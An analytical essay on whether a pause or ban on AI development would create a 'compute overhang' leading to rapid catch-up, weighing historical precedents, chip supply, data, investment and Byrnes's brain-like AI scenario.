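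Heninger also considered Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general became more efficient in those years, and other countries kept producing alcohol, so American producers might have returned with much lower costs. He could not find comparable cost figures, but Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price.

Most of the other graphs showed even less sign of an overhang. Growth after a pause was often no faster than before, and jumps in progress were more likely to follow accelerating growth than a pause. Heninger concludes that AI progress would probably resume at its old pace or more slowly after a ban.

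### Why catch-up is rare

Heninger offers several explanations, which he calls speculative. One is that governments seldom lift a ban completely. The coalition that won the ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, while the restricted industry has lost money and influence. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar in California the following year. The rules have since loosened but are still stricter than before the halt.

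A ban also drives away money and people. Investors can return quickly, but by then students will have chosen other careers and experienced researchers will have left. The evidence on whether money speeds up progress is mixed. According to *Superintelligence 6*, government funding for renewable energy research rose steeply in the early 1980s, with little visible effect on the usual measures of progress.

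Heninger's third explanation is that a pause in AI would reduce demand for AI chips, so the chips would improve more slowly. This did not happen during the neural-network winter because almost nobody was buying GPUs for neural networks.

Nuclear power is his example of a field where nobody expects an overhang. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Supporters hope looser rules could make reactors ten times cheaper, but nobody predicts that they would become a million times cheaper, as they would if the 1960s trend were extended to the present. One reader replied that the cost of materials alone rules out such a fall, but that unused reactor designs are a kind of overhang. The reader thought growth would be slow at first, while the industry rebuilt its workforce and factories, and faster afterwards.

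### The navy between the wars

Another reader proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as an example. The treaty stopped most building of battleships, but aircraft kept improving, and the United States built aircraft carriers quickly once it entered the Second World War. Counting each small escort carrier as 30% of a full-sized one, the reader calculated that the American fleet grew from 7.3 carriers to 61.2 during the war.

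Heninger looked up the total tonnage of the great powers' navies. The figures seemed to show an overhang for the United States and perhaps Italy, but no other country. A naval blogger then persuaded him that the data were too poor to use, partly because they mixed warships with supply ships. The blogger also pointed out that a war with Japan would have set off a building programme with or without a treaty.

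The treaty is also a doubtful example of a pause. Arms Control Wonk (2012) calls the ten-year "naval holiday" a fiction because countries competed instead in heavy cruisers and submarines, which the treaty did not restrict. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) adds that the limits matched what American politicians already wanted.

These examples show a weakness in Heninger's evidence. A pause followed by catch-up is unusual in his several hundred graphs, but few of those technologies had ever faced an outside pause that later ended. Only those few can help show how often catch-up follows a pause. Among them, the land speed record partly caught up and alcohol apparently did not. The sample is too small to estimate a rate, but it casts doubt on any claim that catch-up is the normal result.

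### Where the neural-network winter fits

During the neural-network winter, researchers neglected one approach to AI, partly because computers were too slow for it and partly because it had a poor reputation. The approach was not banned, and AI research as a whole did not stop.

The winter was therefore mostly endogenous by Heninger's definitions, and closer to the case of optical fibre than to that of the land speed record. The fourth generation of fibre needed three changes first, just as neural networks needed GPUs, labelled photographs and a few improvements in training. Heninger accepts that AI could stall for technical reasons and then grow rapidly under a new approach, but he treats this as a separate question from what would follow a ban.

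The two cases also differ in what counts as catching up. After a ban, a technology catches up if it returns to its own earlier trend. Neural networks had no earlier trend in recognising photographs, and AlexNet's jump is usually measured against the older methods it beat. One of Heninger's readers argued that the history of deep learning already proves that overhangs exist, because researchers repeatedly set records by running known algorithms on better hardware. Researchers did this from 2009 to 2012, but their records don't show what happens when a government stops a successful technology and later lets it continue.

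### Neglected approaches that stayed neglected

People tell the story of neural networks because they succeeded. Other approaches could use the same chips and had no comparable revival.

- Genetic programming breeds computer programs by mutation and selection. In 1999 John Koza of Stanford built a cluster of 1,000 Pentium II processors for it, about five times as many processors as the Australian group used for its neural network. By 2007 other researchers were running it on graphics cards. It remained a specialist method.
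- Sparse coding also ran much faster on a GPU in the 2009 experiments of Raina's team, but it never took over a major field.
- Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, is a collection of common-sense rules that people write by hand. At one doubling every two years, computing power grew a million-fold over its first forty years, but hand-written rules did not return to the centre of AI.

Even a popular method could gain little from the new chips. The Amsterdam team ran support vector machines on a GPU in the ImageNet competition a year before neural networks overtook that method.

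Nobody has a full list of neglected approaches, so nobody can calculate what share eventually leap ahead. If the share were one in five, someone in 2005 who expected every unfashionable approach to leap ahead would have been wrong about four out of five.

This selection effect matters more for forecasting what would happen if today's methods reached their limits than for forecasting the effects of a ban on large training runs. If the methods reached their limits, any of many neglected ideas might replace them, and the success of neural networks would do little to show which one. A ban would stop an approach that has already improved with more computing power for over a decade, so the uncertainty would be about how much of the lost growth developers could recover.

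### Stein-Perlman's conditions

Zach Stein-Perlman argues in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if the limit ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and only if progress can return to roughly where it would have been without the limit.

A limit could end suddenly because a law expired, a court struck it down, or a government became alarmed by a rival's progress. Stein-Perlman therefore advises lawmakers to plan for what happens after a limit ends, and suggests a limit that rises gradually.

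For the second condition, he compares two simple models. In one, developers return at once to the path they would have followed without the pause. In the other, they resume at the old rate, so a five-year pause leaves them five years behind for good. He expects the actual outcome to fall between the two. If developers could recover half the lost progress, a five-year pause would end with a jump of two and a half years' progress and leave a lasting delay of two and a half years.

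Developers learn from each training run, which is one reason to expect only partial recovery after a pause. A team would do better on a run of 10^28 operations if it had completed one of 10^27 a year earlier. AI progress also brings in revenue, investment, researchers and data, which speed up further progress and would be lost during a pause.

The growth in training compute after 2012 gives a rough test of these models. Idle chips and longer runs would have allowed 13 doublings, but developers achieved only about 8.5 by around 2016 because they did not yet know how to train one network on thousands of chips. This supports a partial catch-up over several years.

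### A 32,000-fold jump?

*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay written in August 2023, separates two claims that people often confuse: that an overhang would make a pause less useful than it seems, and that it would make a pause worse than no pause at all. The second claim requires a side effect to outweigh the main effect. The essay accepts that this sometimes happens, but argues that each case needs evidence.

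The essay's main argument is that a pause would slow every input at once. Chip makers would invest less in research and factories, and fewer people would enter the field or build its software. Much of this work has to happen in order, so developers could not fully catch up in a few months. An overhang leaves safety researchers less time only if developers use it up faster than they would have passed through the same final stage without a pause. Suppose that stage would have taken two years and takes 18 months after a pause. Researchers would lose six months with the most powerful systems, but the pause might have given them several years.

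A critic replied by estimating how much a three-year pause would enlarge the next training run. Nvidia's 4090 graphics card was about four times as fast as the 3090 at running language models, so three more generations would make chips 64 times better. Better methods would add another factor of 64, and developers willing to double their spending every year would add a factor of eight. Together, these would make the next training run effectively about 32,000 times larger.

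These assumptions are too generous. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in January 2025, so three generations take about six years. The last column of the table instead uses Epoch AI's yearly rates, 1.35-fold for chips and threefold for methods, and keeps the critic's figure for spending.

| Source of growth | Critic's factor | Factor at Epoch AI's rates |
|---|---|---|
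| Chips | 64 | 2.5 |
| Methods | 64 | 27 |
| Spending | 8 | 8 |
| Together | about 32,800 | about 530 |

Without a pause, three more years of fivefold annual growth in training compute, with the same progress in methods, would multiply effective computing power by about 3,400. The critic's figure would put developers almost ten times further ahead after a pause than without one. A 530-fold jump would still be very large, but it assumes that methods improve at full speed while nobody can test them in large runs, and that investors would pay for a run eight times as expensive straight after a ban. Without the extra spending, the jump would be about 66-fold.

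The critics had a stronger case about demand for chips. They pointed out that GPUs were first developed for video games, and that companies would still need chips to run existing models. Several also expected any realistic pause to cover only the largest training runs, so most research on methods could continue. According to the essay, though, a manufacturer that had failed to meet demand during a boom might invest even less if its largest customers cut back.

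A recent restriction at OpenAI supports the critics on this point. In August 2026 the company moved its GPT-6 Astra model into higher-security environments because it might have critical hacking abilities. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week. Other models received 17.2% more, offsetting about 85% of the fall. This was one week at one company, but it suggests that a narrow restriction would leave most chips in use. Their owners could presumably return them to the restricted models just as quickly.

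### When 2012 would be a fair guide

The revival of 2012 would be a good guide to the end of another stall if four conditions held.

1. The main inputs keep improving because other customers pay for them. Gamers did this for GPUs. If the stalled field is itself the main customer, part of the expected store will never exist.

2. The approach can turn extra inputs into better results. In 2012 this was true of neural networks, but most researchers learned it only from the success itself. In a ban on a technology that is already improving, people would know it beforehand.

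3. Somebody can use the inputs soon after the stall ends. Krizhevsky could repeat his experiments for a year on a cheap home computer, and a few groups had kept the necessary skills alive. A run that needs thousands of chips also needs a large budget, working software and people with recent experience. A long ban would erode all of these.

4. The obstacle disappears quickly. ImageNet's results changed most vision researchers' minds within about two years, and no authority had to give permission. A government can make its own limit end much more slowly. If it allowed training runs to grow fourfold every six months, developers would need a year and a half to increase them 64-fold, however many chips they had waiting.

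## How do today's inputs differ from those of 2012?

AI is not in a general stall now. In November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a record of how well the company's models predict text in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the models have improved about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. They wrote the analysis for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

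The record covers pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. The loss, a penalty for bad predictions, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69. If its loss fell at the old rate of 0.022 a year, that probability would rise to 51% after a year, compared with 58% at the new rate of 0.156.

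Tests of finished systems also show fast progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure tasks by how long a skilled person would need to complete them. They found that the length of task a model completes in half of its attempts was doubling about every 3.6 months.

### A stall inside one company

OpenAI's pretraining went through something like a stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that it barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work, while its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept acquiring chips. On this account, when OpenAI solved the problem around March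 2026, it could use two years' worth of both. gw considers this the leading explanation but is not certain of it.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. If OpenAI's pretraining runs did not grow in those years, the next one could have been up to 17 times larger without using a bigger share of the company's chips.

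If gw is right, this is the closest recent parallel to 2012. While pretraining stood still, OpenAI improved its models by other means, chiefly by training them to reason at length before answering. Customers and investors kept paying for the chips, as gamers had paid for the chips later used for neural networks. Progress in AI as a whole sped up in those years. On an Epoch AI index that combines many tests, the best models have gained 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning.

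The jump may also look larger than it was. OpenAI measured it on a small sample of its own code, and Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a later METR note on why two broader measures of capability show no such break in trend. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's losses, which also fell over time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) warns that loss does not capture anything a model learns after pretraining, when it practises tasks by trial and error.

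### Who pays for the chips now

Before 2012, gamers paid for GPUs, but most spending on them is now for AI. In the quarter that Nvidia reported in November 2026, data centres supplied about 93% of its $115.8 billion in revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

A loss of interest in AI would therefore reduce the supply, as Heninger expects a pause to do, but would not end it. The other 7% of Nvidia's revenue is about $8 billion a quarter, roughly eight times the whole company's average quarterly revenue in the year to January 2012. Gamers and Nvidia's other customers could still pay for better graphics cards. But they have little use for the expensive memory and fast connections that let thousands of chips train one model, so the supply of those would probably fall most.

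Chips already installed would remain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) roughly estimates that by the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2022, and that the equivalent of about 16 million were running. This comparison is based on the chips' top speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so it is only a loose guide to how they perform on a given job. The total sold had tripled within a year, so about two thirds of it was less than a year old.

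Such chips age quickly. The software engineer Steve Newman, in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), says most people expected them to last three to five years before better ones replaced them. But rents for four-year-old H100s have recently soared because demand has outrun supply. In a new AI winter, rents would fall. At the 28% yearly loss of value that Cottier and colleagues use, a stock left idle for five years would keep less than a fifth of its value. Much of that loss comes from competition with better chips, so it would be smaller if nobody were designing any. Even so, today's chips would be far more useful to a revival that began after two years than after seventeen.

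Ownership of computing power has also changed. AlexNet needed two graphics cards that any gamer could buy. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle now own 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A researcher with an unfashionable idea that needs thousands of chips would probably have to rent them from one of these five companies.

### How much could one developer gain?

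Headroom is how many times larger a training run could be with existing chips and money. One estimate is how much a leading developer would gain by taking over every AI chip in operation.

OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five developers with the most used less than half. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents of the 16 million:

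16 million ÷ 1.7 million ≈ 9.4

OpenAI could have grown about ninefold, or between 7- and 13-fold across Epoch AI's 90% range for the company's share. With training compute growing fivefold a year, ninefold growth would take less than a year and a half. If all five companies grew together, they could grow only 2.6-fold, because Epoch AI's later estimates for them add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents.

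Nobody could really take over the rest, because some of it runs the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some belongs to smaller AI companies, and long contracts cover much of the remainder. Buying others out is possible but expensive. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025, to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of another.

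In 2012, by contrast, AlexNet used two GPUs. Methods from the next few years could use about 100 at once, 50 times as many, and the Titan supercomputer alone had 9,000 times as many as AlexNet used.

### How much larger could one run be?

The other way is to compare the largest training run on record with the largest machine. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis is the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second at top speed. If the chips ran at a third of that, the rate OpenAI assumed for AlexNet, a run of 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would use

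1.5 million × 2 × 10^15 × ⅓ × 8.64 million ≈ 8.6 × 10^27 operations.

One of the largest training runs with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which Epoch AI put at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Colossus 2 could repeat it in six days. In 100 days it could do 17 times as many operations, or 9 times as many with 16-bit arithmetic, which is about half as fast. With the faster arithmetic, a run of 8.6 months, the longest that makes sense at recent rates of progress, could do 45 times as many.

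The two sums give 9 and 17, even though the second uses less than a tenth of the world's chips, because the first starts from all of a company's computing power and the second from a single training run. Most of a company's computing power never goes into a final training run. About half of OpenAI's served its users in 2025, and most of what it spent on research in 2024 went on experiments. A developer could make its next run several times larger without any more chips by turning away customers and cancelling experiments, and only the second sum includes that gain.

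The second answer also looks better than it should because its starting point is old, as companies now disclose little about their largest training runs. If the computation used in the largest run grows fivefold a year, the largest run of December 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 operations. Colossus 2 could perform less than twice that many.

In 100 days, the Titan supercomputer could have done about 360,000 times the arithmetic used to train AlexNet. Even a single 100-day run on every AI chip working at the end of 2025 would have been only about 180 times the size of Grok 4's training run. A somewhat larger machine is coming. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

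### From overhang to crunch

Newman argues that a similar release followed ChatGPT's appearance in November 2022. Factories were already making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for games, and could switch quickly to new designs. Vast amounts of text were already digital. Most office work had moved onto computers, where an AI system could take it over. Newman compares this to the spread of the World Wide Web in the 1990s, when homes and offices already had computers, modems and telephone lines.

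By Newman's figures, the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022. The essay also says capacity doubles every seven months. At that rate it would have grown only about 170-fold by the spring of 2026, so growth must have been much faster at the beginning. That would fit people using up a stored supply quickly at first and then more slowly.

Newman's essay is therefore good evidence that inputs can accumulate more than once, but it also suggests that little of the current stock is left. The stock existed largely because AI used only a small part of the world's chip-factory capacity and could take more. One analyst Newman cites forecasts that AI will take most of the world's memory-chip output in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Taking the remaining 31% would then increase AI's supply by only 45%. The memory-chip shortage has already raised the prices of laptops and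 phones.

Chips are also in short supply rather than lying idle. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, reported in April that leading AI companies feared they had bought too little computing power, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Newman does not expect the shortage to stop progress. New factories are going up, better methods get more out of each chip, and AI may speed up its own development as the overhang runs out.

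### A trillion dollars a year

AlexNet's final run used about $7 worth of hardware. Its successors could cost 100,000 times more and still be cheap for a large company, so money was the largest unused input in 2012. AI companies and their suppliers now spend close to $1 trillion a year on chips and data centres. That is almost 1% of world output and 3% of the American economy, so another hundredfold rise would take everything the world produces.

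Before that, leading developers could still grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power. If OpenAI and Anthropic have a fifth of it and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, they will have about four fifths within five years. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require investment to more than double every year. With chip performance per dollar rising 49% a year, investment would have to grow about 2.7-fold annually, from $1 trillion to $140 trillion in five years. Large cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year.

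Investment in AI chips could shrink. An index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value in October and November 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and delays to data centres. Share prices can fall without chip orders being cancelled, and computing power was scarce only months earlier. But AI investment now takes most of the operating profits of the companies leading the AI build-out, so further growth depends increasingly on outside money. A pullback by investors would affect the chips at once, whereas the financial troubles of the 1980s AI companies could not have affected the graphics cards of 2012.

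### Text

The number of photographs on the web was doubling about every 20 months before 2012, but labels were scarce. Language models don't need separate labels because the next word in the text serves as the label, but training them has used a much larger share of the available data. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

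Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models of 2025 on about 36 trillion tokens, one of the largest training sets a company has disclosed. The available stock of text is about eight times that size. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that the best amount of training text grows only with about the square root of compute, so eight times the text would suit a run with nearly 70 times the compute. At the recent pace of growth, training runs would reach that size in about two and a half years. People are producing new text far too slowly to keep up.

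Developers can also make data, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo Zero. They can have a language model attempt thousands of problems in mathematics or programming, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the attempts that worked. Such data is hard to get where answers can't be checked easily. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on other models' output lose the rarer patterns in human writing, though later work found that keeping the human text in the training data largely prevents this.

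Synthetic examples, unlike the photographs on Flickr, take computing power to produce, so a stall would cut off their supply along with the supply of chips.

### People who try everything

By 2012, perhaps 300 people had learned how to train deep networks from an experienced teacher. The NIPS conference, now called NeurIPS, received about 1,470 papers that year and more than 21,500 in 2025. A simple technique like the rectified linear unit would be much less likely to go unnoticed today.

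AI systems now do some AI research, so companies are becoming able to use chips to produce some of their research labour, as well as some of their data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that most of the acceleration was probably due to AI doing research. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has.

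Most people working on AI today pursue variations of one approach, as most researchers did during the neural-network winter, and a large field can neglect an idea as thoroughly as a small one. The leading American companies also publish little of what they learn, so much of today's practical knowledge is held by a few firms and might be lost in a long stall. Backpropagation and convolutional networks survived the winter partly because anyone could read about them.

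### A brain on a gaming card

The best case for expecting another 2012 comes from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, and it does not depend on how many chips OpenAI could collect. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that language models are the wrong kind of system to reach superintelligence, and that a far more efficient kind exists but nobody has discovered it yet.

Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. Its roughly 100 million repeating units look much alike, and Byrnes thinks they all run one general learning method. The design fits into a small genome. Without modification, it let people invent farming, computers and rockets, none of which evolution had prepared them for. Nobody knows how this method works, so at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

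Byrnes guesses that a machine using this method could match a human, and learn everything from scratch, on something like a single gaming GPU. Training it would take a thousandth of the compute language models used in 2022. Once the method did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take perhaps 30 person-years of work or less, and two years at most. By then there would already be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies. There would also be a stock of ideas in some 100,000 detailed neuroscience papers, which would suddenly make sense. Byrnes expects all this in 5 to 25 years, with little confidence in the dates.

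In this scenario, demand for language models pays for the chips, as demand for video games once did, and a small group with a neglected idea benefits. The proportions are similar. One H100 is a sixteen-millionth of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and AlexNet's two cards were about one part in 21 million of Nvidia's. If Byrnes is right, there is millions of times more computing power than needed, and both estimates above are irrelevant. A collapse in spending on language models would do little to change this, since the chips would still be there for several years.

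One objection is that somebody would have found such a method already. Byrnes concedes that valuable breakthroughs seldom lie around for years, but gives examples that did, such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, and adds that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize. Mathematicians did fail to prove it for more than 160 years, which supports his point, but the proof came in November 2026 with the help of AI. That counts against his expectation that language models will remain ordinary research tools, like a programming library or a search engine. If they can help to settle questions that difficult, they may well help to find the new method too, and the companies that own most of the chips would then probably have it first. Byrnes answers that it would hardly matter who found it, because the dangerous part comes afterwards.

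Another difficulty for the argument is that no brain-like rival has appeared, even though anyone has been able to buy a powerful gaming card for years. Neural networks broke through within about three years of one graphics card becoming enough to test them properly. Either the method needs more computing power than Byrnes thinks, or the missing idea is hard to find. Byrnes would choose the second explanation. But then the method has yet to be invented, whereas LeCun had a working convolutional network 23 years before AlexNet. This would be an overhang in the older, narrower sense, where the chips exist but the invention doesn't, and nobody can use the number of chips to predict when the invention will come.

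I find the speed harder to accept than the idea itself.

Byrnes sees nothing that would slow a brain-like system down between its first impressive result and superintelligence. One possible delay is learning to train a single system on thousands of chips, which took researchers about five years after 2012. A brain-like method might skip that step, because Byrnes thinks one gaming card would be enough, but nothing in the history of deep learning has moved that fast.

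### Input by input

| Input | Around 2012 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the chips | Mostly gamers | AI: data centres supply about 93% of Nvidia's revenue |
| Gain from using more of the existing chips | 50-fold with the methods of the next few years, 9,000-fold with all of Titan | About 9-fold for OpenAI, 2.6-fold for the top five together |
| Largest machine against a large known run, over 100 days | About 360,000 times AlexNet | About 17 times Grok 4, and under twice a run on the current trend |
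| Money | About $7 of hardware for AlexNet's final run | Close to $1 trillion a year across the industry |
| Data | Photographs doubling every 20 months, few of them labelled | About 300 trillion tokens of human text, with perhaps an eighth in one training set, plus synthetic data |
| People | About 300 with good training in deep networks | Many thousands, helped by AI systems |
| Methods | Published, and mostly neglected | Quickly tried if they suit language models, and often secret |
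| If interest in AI collapsed | Chips and photographs would keep coming | New chips, money and synthetic data would all shrink, and installed chips would age |
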